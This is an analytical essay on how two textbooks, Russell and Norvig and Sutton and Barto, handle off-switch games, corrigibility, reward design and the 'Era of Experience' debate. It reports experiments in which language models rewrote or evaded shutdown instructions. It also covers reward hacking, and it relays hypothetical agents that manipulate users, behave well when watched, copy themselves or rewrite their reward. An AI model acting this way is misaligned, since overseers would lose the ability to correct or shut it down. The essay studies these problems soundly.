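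The critic's machine wouldn't be very useful, though. If Robbie received 50 points for being off, it would switch itself off immediately and Harriet would have no hotel. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier researchers who tried to adjust a robot's utility function in this way could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and pressing it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss Thornley's later proof of the same difficulty. A robot discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer its button either pressed or unpressed, and will then try to make people press it or prevent them from doing so.

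Benavoli and colleagues propose that the value of shutting down should depend on what the person has just said, and that an instruction to shut down should have absolute priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could make up for ignoring it. They acknowledge that such a rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

The reply to the critic also relies on the theorem's assumption, which contains the hardest part of the problem. Engineers can't install Harriet's payoff in a robot directly, so they use a reward signal that stands in for it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes what can go wrong when a machine treats that signal as correct. The machine can switch itself off, which gives a reward of 0 forever, or it can tamper with the signal so that every later step gives more than twice the highest normal reward. The signal also mistakenly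 gives some catastrophes a positive reward. A machine that only maximises expected reward has no reason to switch itself off here, even if it is very unsure about the state of the world. Only uncertainty about whether the signal reflects what people want could give it a reason to do so.

Language models have already resisted shutdown in experiments. Benavoli and colleagues describe one by Schlatter and others, who gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction to continue. Like Palisade's chess experiments, this one doesn't test the remedy that Russell and Norvig propose. The simple pursuit of a goal also doesn't easily explain why most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which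 normally takes precedence over what a user writes.

### When Harriet makes mistakes

So far, Harriet has always known what is good for her. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 18 − 26e

Booking at once is still worth 10, so waiting is better only if Harriet's error rate, e, is below 8/26, or about 0.31. This threshold is calculated from the textbook's numbers and is not a published result. It suggests that Harriet could be wrong almost a third of the time before Robbie would do better by ignoring her.

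The limit is much lower when Robbie is more confident. If it believed the booking was worth between −10 and +90, booking at once would be worth 40 and waiting would be worth 40.5 − 41e. Robbie would then stop asking if Harriet was wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, even though there would still be a one in ten chance that she didn't want the room.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

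probability that Harriet allows the booking = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

If β is close to zero, she is almost always right, and if it is very large, her choice is nearly random. With β = 10, she is wrong 27 per cent of the time about a room worth 10 to her and 5 per cent of the time about a room worth 30. Over the original range from −40 to +60, she makes the wrong choice about 14 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if that error rate were the same for every room, because most of her mistakes are about rooms that hardly matter to her.

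For the case in which Robbie's beliefs form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

incentive to wait = σ² × average responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a correction

"Responsiveness" is how quickly Harriet becomes more likely to allow the booking as its value to her rises. A correction is any decision that goes against Robbie's best guess. Robbie therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure and when Harriet's answers depend strongly on what she wants, and less when it has a firm opinion that she might overrule. If Robbie is completely certain, σ² is zero, and it will accept her decision only if she never makes a mistake.

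Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car would be right to ignore the toddler's commands, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But the same formula applies to adults. A machine that is confident in its own plan and rates its owner's judgement as poor will override her, and it may be wrong about both.

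Designers can't solve this by making Robbie as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that receives a noisy observation of what its customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of that observation. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

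They also point out that their model has an important limitation, because the human's decision is its only source of information about what she wants. A real assistant might have access to Harriet's old hotel reviews. It could then disable the switch, read the reviews and decide for itself what she wants.

### When Robbie has the wrong model

Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared robots that decide whether to follow an order with a robot that always obeys. With a perfect model of the person, a robot can always do better than blind obedience, and they think designers should aim for this in the long term. With an imperfect model, the result depends on the kind of mistake. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant details obeys more. Suppose Robbie's model covers price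 and location but not noise. If Harriet refuses a cheap, central room above a nightclub, Robbie will tend to treat her refusal as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple, so that any errors are on the side of obedience.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, thinks that shutdown should depend on fewer assumptions. He constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the hotel example, such an error might leave Robbie believing that the booking was worth between 10 and 60 when it could really be worth −40. Robbie would then regard any refusal as a mistake, and even a tiny chance of a refusal would lead it to book without asking. Carey would prefer a machine that shuts down as long as one small, verified module works,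 even if the rest of its beliefs are wrong.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate about whether the behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. Carey's argument is the better one when the machine is powerful. An off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and in his cases the mistake that makes the switch necessary also stops it from working. Milli and colleagues' approach seems good enough for a hotel booking, which Harriet can cancel the next day.

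In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later gave four conditions that together guarantee that a machine playing an assistance game is "shutdown aligned". The machine must control whether it shuts down, and the human must never request a shutdown that isn't needed. The other two amount to the machine knowing everything the human bases her decision on. These conditions are demanding, and a machine with that much knowledge would have little need to ask the human anything.

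Modelling the human's mistakes is also a problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) restated the problem in formal game theory and allowed for an irrational human. Benavoli and colleagues object that this irrational human tries to minimise her own utility, which is not how people make mistakes, and that the robot never learns her preferences. In their own version, the human tells the robot some of her preferences and makes errors because her abilities are limited. They prove that such a robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that relies on single best predictions, the usual output of a neural network, does not represent this uncertainty.

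They also show that some apparent irrationality comes from the questions people are asked. Someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. A robot will interpret this as unreliable judgement, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't say" would avoid the problem, but the people whose choices train language models usually have to pick one of two answers.

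### Paperclips and staples

In the hotel example, Harriet can only approve or refuse. In the assistance games of section 18.2, she also acts, and Robbie learns from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines these games formally. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how actions change the state. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human act.

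A robot can share the human's reward without copying her desires. If Robbie sees that Harriet wants coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

Russell and Norvig adapt an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth t to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − t, where t is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Robbie doesn't know t and can't ask.

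If Harriet were working alone, she would make two paperclips whenever t was above 0.5 and two staples whenever it was below. But suppose that Robbie responds to each choice as follows:

| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92t |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) |

The middle row is always worth 51, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth t + (1 − t) = 1. Harriet should switch from one of each to two paperclips when

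92t = 51, so t = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

By symmetry, she should make two staples if t is below about 0.446. In between, she should make one of each, even though she could do slightly better on her own turn by making two of the item she prefers.

For example, suppose t = 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so Harriet gives up 0.04 by making one of each. Robbie infers from her choice that she has no strong preference, so he makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Harriet's teaching and Robbie's learning both follow from the shared reward, so neither had to be programmed.

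Robbie's responses also have to make sense given how Harriet behaves. If every value of t is equally likely at the start, Robbie can infer from two paperclips that t is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777. Ninety paperclips are then worth about 70 on average, and 50 of each item are worth 50. If Harriet makes one of each, t averages 0.5, so 90 of either item would be worth 45, and 50 of each is better. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

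Teaching raises the average total only slightly here, from 69.0 if Harriet chose as though Robbie didn't exist to about 69.3. The example shows that ordinary expert behaviour isn't always the best way to communicate a preference, but not that the difference is usually important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer difference in a simulated navigation task. The robot learned little beyond the best location from an expert who went straight there. It learned a better estimate of the rewards from a demonstration designed to teach, which also visited other good areas.

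*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a kitchen game in which the person's best move can be to do nothing, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe she wants.

These signals work only if both players interpret them the same way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done with different preferences. Making one of each means "no strong preference" only because Harriet would have made two paperclips if she had liked paperclips much more. A new user who hasn't learned this convention might make one of each just to try both machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their optimal strategies assume perfect coordination in advance, which a real system can't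 take for granted.

### Larger games and a limit on learning

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan what to learn as well as what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner could solve the game while tracking only the state and the robot's beliefs about θ. This is much easier than solving a general game in which several players have private information, but it can still take far too long.

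By 2025 researchers could handle considerably larger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose authors include Russell and Dragan, presents what it calls the first scalable approach to solving them and applies it to an assistant in a setting based on Minecraft. The reward parameter has about 10^400 possible values there, compared with the single number t in the office supplies example. The paper proposes assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, partly because an assistant that knows it can't see the user's goal may have less incentive to deceive the user. Minecraft is still a simulation with known rules, so the result is stronger evidence about computation than about whether such an assistant would understand people outside a game.

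Russell also co-wrote a more theoretical paper. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact over T rounds. The human observes something about the world that the assistant can't see, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. The paper compares their total utility with what the best pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. Its algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of that amount, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds is multiplied by 16.

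They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. A proof that an assistant will do at least 63 per cent as well as possible is much weaker than the "provably beneficial" machines Russell and Norvig hope for would suggest. But this limits only what an efficient algorithm can guarantee in every game, and an assistant might do much better in the games that people need help with.

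### Inferring what somebody wants

Section 22.6 covers inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behaviour and works out the reward behind it. One motivation is that rewards written by hand easily go wrong. In the third edition, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall, Russell and Norvig described a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

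The inference usually relies on Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The machine needs a model of how people behave given what they want. A common one is the same kind of noisy rationality as in the off-switch paper. If Harriet is choosing between hotels A and B, then

P(A) = exp(u_A/β) / (exp(u_A/β) + exp(u_B/β))

Suppose that hotel A is quiet, hotel B is cheap, and Robbie thinks Harriet is equally likely to care about quiet or price. If she cares about quiet, A is worth 3 to her and B is worth 1. If she cares about price, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. With β = 1, she would choose A 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. If she chooses A, the probability that she cares about quiet rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A second such choice would raise it to about 0.91.

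However, more observations don't always help. If hotel A also serves a good breakfast, a Harriet who cares only about breakfast might give the hotels the same values, 3 and 1. Robbie could watch her choose between these two hotels for years without learning which explanation was right. It would learn this when it first booked her a quiet hotel with no breakfast.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour for more general reasons too. If every outcome were worth the same to Harriet, any choice would be optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a perfectly rational person does. Doubling all the values leaves her best choice unchanged. In the noisy model, doubling both the values and β leaves every probability unchanged, so a careless person with strong preferences looks exactly like a careful person with weak ones. This ambiguity matters if Robbie has to weigh her wishes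 against somebody else's.

Some algorithms resolve the ambiguity by choosing one reward function, such as the one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Others keep a probability for each candidate. The choice affects safety as well as accuracy, because a robot that settles on one reward function is certain about what Harriet wants, and by the off-switch theorem a robot with that certainty gains nothing by asking her.

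The model of human behaviour matters as much as the algorithm. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens when a robot is wrong about how people deviate from rationality, for example by being short-sighted. Irrational behaviour could reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour, but only to a robot with a precise model of the irrationality. Getting just the type of irrationality right still led to significantly better inferences than assuming random noise, so a designer's model can be somewhat wrong but should not treat every human mistake as noise.

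### What students can practise

These passages are strong on mathematics but weak on exercises. *Making Simple Decisions*, the chapter 16 page on the book's exercise site, AIMA Exercises, has problems about used cars, lotteries and airport sites, but none about off switches. In the closest problem, students prove that the value of information is never negative. This is most of what they would need to prove the off-switch theorem, but the problem doesn't connect the result to a machine that somebody might want to turn off.

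AIMA Exercises' *Making Complex Decisions* includes game theory problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma and several auctions, but no assistance games. These problems probably predate the new material, because they are listed under chapter 17, where the third edition covered game theory, rather than chapter 18.

One of them is nevertheless a good exercise on reward misspecification, although it doesn't use the term. In 1999 the National Hockey League wanted more exciting overtime, so it began giving a point to teams that lost in overtime. Students work out when two teams would both benefit from secretly agreeing to tie in regular time and then compete properly in overtime. They then learn that after the change overtime produced a winner more often, as the league had hoped, but more games went to overtime. They have to say what this suggests about possible collusion.

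## Sutton and Barto: reward as the definition of a goal, and its dangers

Russell and Norvig object to machines that pursue a fixed objective written by people. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* is the standard guide to building such machines. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward, so an agent given a mistaken reward learns to do the wrong thing.

The first edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) has 322 pages. The second edition, Sutton and Barto (2018), is about twice as long and ends with discussions of reward design and the future of AI. The first edition has no section on either topic. Both editions are free on Sutton and Barto's website.

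### A goal as a single number

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Sutton and Barto define the agent's goal as collecting the largest possible total reward over the long run. They base this on what they call the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

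Sutton and Barto's examples make it look easy to define a goal with reward. A robot learning to walk receives reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot in a maze loses a point for every step until it escapes. A third robot, which collects empty drink cans in an office, receives 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

The can-collecting robot's behaviour can depend on one number, the penalty for needing a rescue. The robot ends up with a full battery whether it goes home to recharge, for a reward of 0, or runs out of power and is rescued, for a reward of −3. If the designer forgot the penalty, the robot would do better to keep searching until its battery died, because it might find a few more cans first and would be recharged anyway. The −3 represents the trouble a rescue causes people, but nothing in the robot's environment determines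 whether the penalty should be 3 or 30.

Not every goal fits the hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that it holds only if a person's preferences satisfy the usual conditions of expected utility theory and one more about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. The usual conditions require that she can compare any two outcomes, and that no outcome is so important that no risk to it, however small, is worth taking. Benavoli and colleagues' ideas about shutdown violate both of these requirements. They let a person answer "I can't say" instead of comparing two options, and they give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it.

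Risk is also awkward to express as expected total reward. A delivery robot that always receives a reward of 10 has the same expected total as one that receives 30 half the time and −10 the other half, but a hospital would probably care a great deal which one it bought. The designer could increase the penalty for bad deliveries, but would first have to decide how much the hospital minds them.

For most practical purposes, a designer can probably assume that a suitable reward exists, but the reward hypothesis is no help in finding it. King Midas asked for the wrong thing even though his real preferences may have been consistent.

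### Rewarding the result, not the method

Sutton and Barto give their main advice on choosing a reward in section 3.2. They write that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game. They say the reward is for communicating "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

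Breaking this rule can do a lot of damage with very small numbers. Suppose the designer of a racing game gives an agent 10 points for finishing and, to help it learn the course, 1 point each time it passes a checkpoint. The agent can turn round and pass the same checkpoint again every second step. Like most of the agents in the book, it discounts the future, so a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^(k − 1) times its face value. With γ = 0.9,

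value of circling the checkpoint = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

value of finishing from k steps away = 10 × 0.9^(k − 1)

| Steps to the finish | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 5.26 | Finish |
| 4 | 7.29 | 5.26 | Finish |
| 7 | 5.31 | 5.26 | Finish |
| 8 | 4.78 | 5.26 | Circle |
| 12 | 3.14 | 5.26 | Circle |

If the checkpoint is eight or more steps from the finish, the agent never finishes the race. A bigger prize for finishing would help, but it would have to be about 39 for a checkpoint 20 steps away, and the designer would have to recalculate it for every new course. Making the agent more far-sighted makes the problem worse, though a designer might expect it to help. With γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 50, and the agent will not finish even when the line is one step away.

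Steven Byrnes (2025) mentions the best-known real case in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a learning agent accumulated points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course.

Designers add checkpoints for a good reason. If the only reward is at the end, an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach it and so never learn anything. Sutton and Barto's solution is to leave the reward alone and put the hint in the value function, which is the agent's estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state onwards:

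estimated value of a state = designer's initial guess + correction learned from experience

If the designer guesses that states near the finish are valuable, the agent heads there from the start. Experience can correct the guess where it is wrong, because the guess itself gives the agent no reward. Sutton and Barto warn that supplying such a guess won't always speed up learning.

In the notes to the chapter they add that the method is equivalent to "potential-based shaping", which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. There the designer gives each state a rating, and each move earns a bonus of

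γ × rating of the new state − rating of the old state

In the racing game, if the checkpoint is rated 1.11 and everywhere else 0, the agent gains 1 point when it reaches the checkpoint and loses 1.11 when it turns back. Because the loss comes one step later, discounting reduces it to 1, which cancels the gain, so the agent earns nothing by circling.

Exercise 3.7 lets students practise spotting a bad reward. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and sees no improvement in its escapes. Students have to explain what is going wrong and whether she has effectively communicated what she wants. She hasn't, because the robot earns 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. Either a penalty for every step or discounting would fix this. The exercise takes five minutes, needs no special vocabulary, and addresses reward misspecification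 more directly than any problem on the Russell and Norvig exercise pages on simple and complex decisions.

### Reward design by trial and error

In Chapter 3, Sutton and Barto assume that the designer can easily recognise success, as in chess. In Section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", they consider harder cases, such as a household robot that must do many different jobs well. They write that agents "can discover unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward", and that some of these may be undesirable or even dangerous. They call this a longstanding and critical challenge for any method based on optimisation.

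According to Sutton and Barto, designers usually choose a reward by informal trial and error. They train the agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward if it learned the wrong thing or learned too slowly, and try again.

A program can also search for a good reward. The designer defines a set of candidate rewards and a high-level objective that expresses what she really wants. The program trains an agent on each candidate, scores the resulting behaviour by that objective, and keeps the best candidate. Sutton and Barto compare this to evolution, which selects animals by how many of their offspring survive, while the animals themselves learn from other rewards, such as pleasant tastes.

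Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto concluded from experiments in 2009 that an agent's goal should sometimes differ from its designer's. An animal can't measure the nutrients in its food or count its future descendants, so it does better by seeking certain tastes than by trying to maximise its fitness directly. This is consistent with the advice about chess, which works when the agent can observe the result its designer cares about, as a chess program can observe a win. An agent that can't observe that result may have to pursue a substitute.

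Stand-ins can also cause problems. Sutton and Barto admit that our sense of taste may harm us in environments unlike those of our ancestors. A fondness for sugar was useful when sugar came from ripe fruit, but it is much less useful in a supermarket. The automatic search has a similar weakness, because somebody must still write the high-level objective. If that objective leaves out something important, the search will find the reward that best serves the incomplete objective.

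The book offers little to readers who don't yet know how to measure success. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) count "merely 4 paragraphs" on designing a reward without a known performance metric. Section 17.4 runs to three pages, but most of it covers helping an agent learn faster or searching for a reward when the designer already has an objective to guide the search. Sutton and Barto also discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a written objective, but they caution that it relies on strong assumptions, including knowledge of how the environment works.

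### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues show what happens when researchers have to design rewards without much guidance. They examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors.

A good reward for driving is hard to design because it has to cover progress, collisions, the law, fuel and comfort, and reflect the interests of passengers, cyclists, regulators and people who live beside the road. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one reward function serves all these people better than another. They therefore offer eight simple checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a definite fault, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

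| What to look for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a method as well as measuring results |
| Wrong ordering | The reward ranks two trips differently from how people agree they should rank |
| Wrong attitude to risk | The agent accepts more or less danger than people would |
| Loopholes | The reward explicitly encourages bad behaviour that the agent has learned |
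| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something people care about |
| Redundant attributes | The reward measures the same result twice |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward to make the agent perform better |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount |

At least 13 of the 19 papers broke Sutton and Barto's rule by rewarding a way of driving, and another two arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep the steering straight or avoid changing lanes. These habits are reasonable but sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as encouraging a method is partly subjective, but the examples make the general pattern fairly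 clear.

The check on risk needs only some arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 for completing a trip, loses 10 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of a crash, driving is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 1 − 10p > 0, so p < 1/11

This car would set off even if it had a 9 per cent chance of crashing. The designer would need a penalty of about a million to stop it taking any trip with more than a one in a million chance of a crash. A penalty of 10 looks severe next to a prize of 1, so somebody might choose it without doing this calculation. Most of the published rewards, and in some tests all of them, failed on shaping, ordering or risk.

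Knox and colleagues also found that trial-and-error reward design was widespread. Sutton and Barto describe it as normal practice, but Knox and colleagues treat it as a warning sign, because a designer who changes the reward until the agent performs well may no longer know what the reward measures. They recommend keeping two separate functions, one that measures results and one that guides the agent's learning, and tuning only the second. It is still legitimate to observe the agent to discover what the first function has left out.

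This is good advice, and it could have come from chapter 3. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, and the study doesn't show how companies design rewards for cars on the road today. But it suggests that a rule many researchers must have read as students had a limited effect on their later work.

### Wishes and control engineering

"The Future of Artificial Intelligence", the last section (17.6) of the 2018 book, discusses warnings that AI threatens society and even humanity. Sutton and Barto start with a 2000 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who invoked Prometheus, the bringer of fire, and Pandora, whose box released evils on the world. Simon argued that people are designers of their future, not just spectators, and can tip the balance towards Prometheus.

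Sutton and Barto then explain that some of the warnings apply particularly to reinforcement learning, because a designer who specifies what she wants only indirectly, through a reward, won't know how closely the agent will follow her wishes until it has finished learning. They cite Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. They also quote Norbert Wiener, whose warning about machines Russell and Norvig use too, on the story of the monkey's paw: "it grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". In that story, a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

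These stories fit reinforcement learning better than they fit most software, because the agent, like the magic, finds its own way to achieve the goal it is given. Sutton and Barto say that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find a surprising way to collect a lot of reward, sometimes by solving the problem in a clever new way and sometimes by violating a consideration the designer had never thought of. They don't describe a specific case, though they could have covered the boat in Coast Runners in two sentences.

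In one sentence on remedies, Sutton and Barto say that engineers have reduced the risks of optimisation by adding constraints, by restricting optimisation to robust or risk-sensitive policies, and by optimising several objectives at once. For example, the designer of a hospital delivery robot could forbid it to enter operating theatres, choose routes that stay acceptable when a corridor is blocked, and keep separate scores for speed and patient comfort. These measures would all help, but someone must still think to exclude the operating theatres. The ban and the separate scores also fit a little awkwardly with the reward hypothesis, because neither reduces everything to one number. Sutton and Barto say that more research is needed, and that keeping an agent's goal "attuned to our own remains a challenge".

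Sutton and Barto discuss in more detail the risks an agent poses while it is still learning. In a simulator it can make mistakes without hurting anyone, and most applications in 2018 trained their agents this way. Simulators are much less reliable when the outcome depends on how people behave, as in education, healthcare and transport. Sutton and Barto also think reinforcement learning can reach its full potential only if agents learn in the real world, where they have to try unfamiliar actions to find out which ones work. The problem is to let them do so while keeping the probability of harm acceptably low.

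Sutton and Barto look to control engineering for ways to manage risk. Engineers who design automatic controllers for aircraft and chemical plants have always faced the possibility of catastrophe, and they manage it with careful models, extensive testing and proofs that a controller will remain stable. The proofs' guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, but automatic control would be much less useful without such proofs. Sutton and Barto consider extending these methods to reinforcement learning one of the most pressing areas for research.

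Their case study on web advertising is a good example of this kind of caution. Researchers at Adobe wanted to try new policies for choosing which offers to show customers on a bank's website. Deploying an untested policy might have lost money, so they used records collected under a different policy to estimate how well each new one would do, and calculated how confident they could be in the estimate. A student could apply the same idea to a medical or industrial system.

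Sutton and Barto miss an opportunity to discuss reward design in the same case study. The agent received a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A policy that maximised the chance of an immediate click did best on clicks per visit, while one that planned ahead did best on clicks per visitor, for instance by leading people "down a sales funnel" over several visits. Sutton and Barto explain clearly that the choice of measure determines which policy does better. They don't ask whether either measure reflects the interests of the customers, who might end up with loans they didn't need.

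Sutton and Barto conclude that the hazards of reinforcement learning are "not completely different" from those that engineers have already managed successfully. This is the most debatable claim in the section. An aircraft can behave in ways its engineers did not foresee, but it doesn't make plans that take the engineers into account. The comparison is therefore convincing for a learning system that controls a chemical plant's valves, but weaker for one that can predict what its designers will do and act on that prediction.

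### What the second edition added

Section 17.4 runs for three pages, from page 469 to the start of section 17.5 on page 472, and section 17.6 runs for four, from page 475 to page 478. These seven dedicated pages make up 1.5 per cent of the main text, which ends on page 480. The share is almost the same as in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig. It would fall to about 1.25 per cent without the opening page of 17.6, which is about progress in AI and its links with psychology, and rise to 1.7 per cent if section 3.2 were counted as well as all of 17.6.

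The first edition (1998) has no real counterpart to either section. Its table of contents lists nothing on reward design, safety or the future of AI, and in the preface to the second edition Sutton and Barto write that the final chapter "now includes" a discussion of societal impacts. The only possible exception is section 3.2, "Goals and Rewards", which appears in both editions.

The new material is easy to miss. For a one-semester course, Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten chapters in order, with optional extra topics, but the main discussion of safety is in section 17.6. A footnote in chapter 3 refers to section 17.4 but not to 17.6. But every course they suggest includes chapter 3, even broader courses on AI or machine learning, so nearly every student should see the chess example.

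Sutton and Barto discuss reward design in their own voice but mostly report the larger dangers as other people's warnings, though they say that people should heed them. Neither Section 17.4 nor Section 17.6 has exercises. The only equation, which adds an initial guess to the value function, is relevant because it lets a designer help the agent without changing its goal.

### The dispute over "The Era of Experience"

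Sutton returned to the question of where rewards should come from in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. They argue that AI systems have relied too heavily on human data. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, but people can't reward an idea whose merits they don't recognise. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happens. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

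They recognise that an agent pursuing one such measure would be hard to direct, so they suggest a reward that changes with the user's wishes. If she asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps into a single reward. The agent optimises this reward, while a slower process uses her feedback to adjust the combination and make her more satisfied. This is the two-level search of section 17.4, with the user's feedback in place of the designer's high-level objective.

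Silver and Sutton say that agents acting on their own for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop imitating human thinking may be harder to interpret. But they expect some safety benefits too. An agent could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. If it had been told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare changing the reward in this way to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them, and admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

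This proposal goes against the advice in chapter 3. Steps and hours of sleep are subgoals, like capturing pieces in chess, and an agent might find ways to increase them without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton answer that the user will notice and the reward will change. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the agent can do before then and whether it tampers with the feedback.

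Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, thinks it is nowhere near good enough. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it earns reward for its user's Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure or manipulate her into approving. He argues that the second level doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous when a capable enough agent pursues it.

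He adds that even a well-chosen reward might not be enough. Such an agent judges plans by a learned value function, which can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because she expects to regret the result, even though taking it would be rewarding. This is sensible for her, but a programmer would have less reason to want an agent that protected its current aims in the same way. The reward corrects the value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward.

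Most of Byrnes's argument concerns the trial and error that Sutton and Barto describe in section 17.4. He agrees that training an agent, watching it and correcting the reward works well today, and he expects it to keep working for some time. He says it stops working once an agent is good enough at planning to treat its programmers' corrections as another obstacle. The agent might then behave well while they are watching and look for a way to avoid being switched off. Success with weaker agents would give little warning of this, because the method could still correct them.

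Replying to Byrnes's post, one reader wondered whether developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't much use. Byrnes answered that companies probably can train today's language models not to lie and cheat so flagrantly, but he was concerned about future systems that rely far more on reinforcement learning. Sutton also replied on X, and Byrnes responded there.

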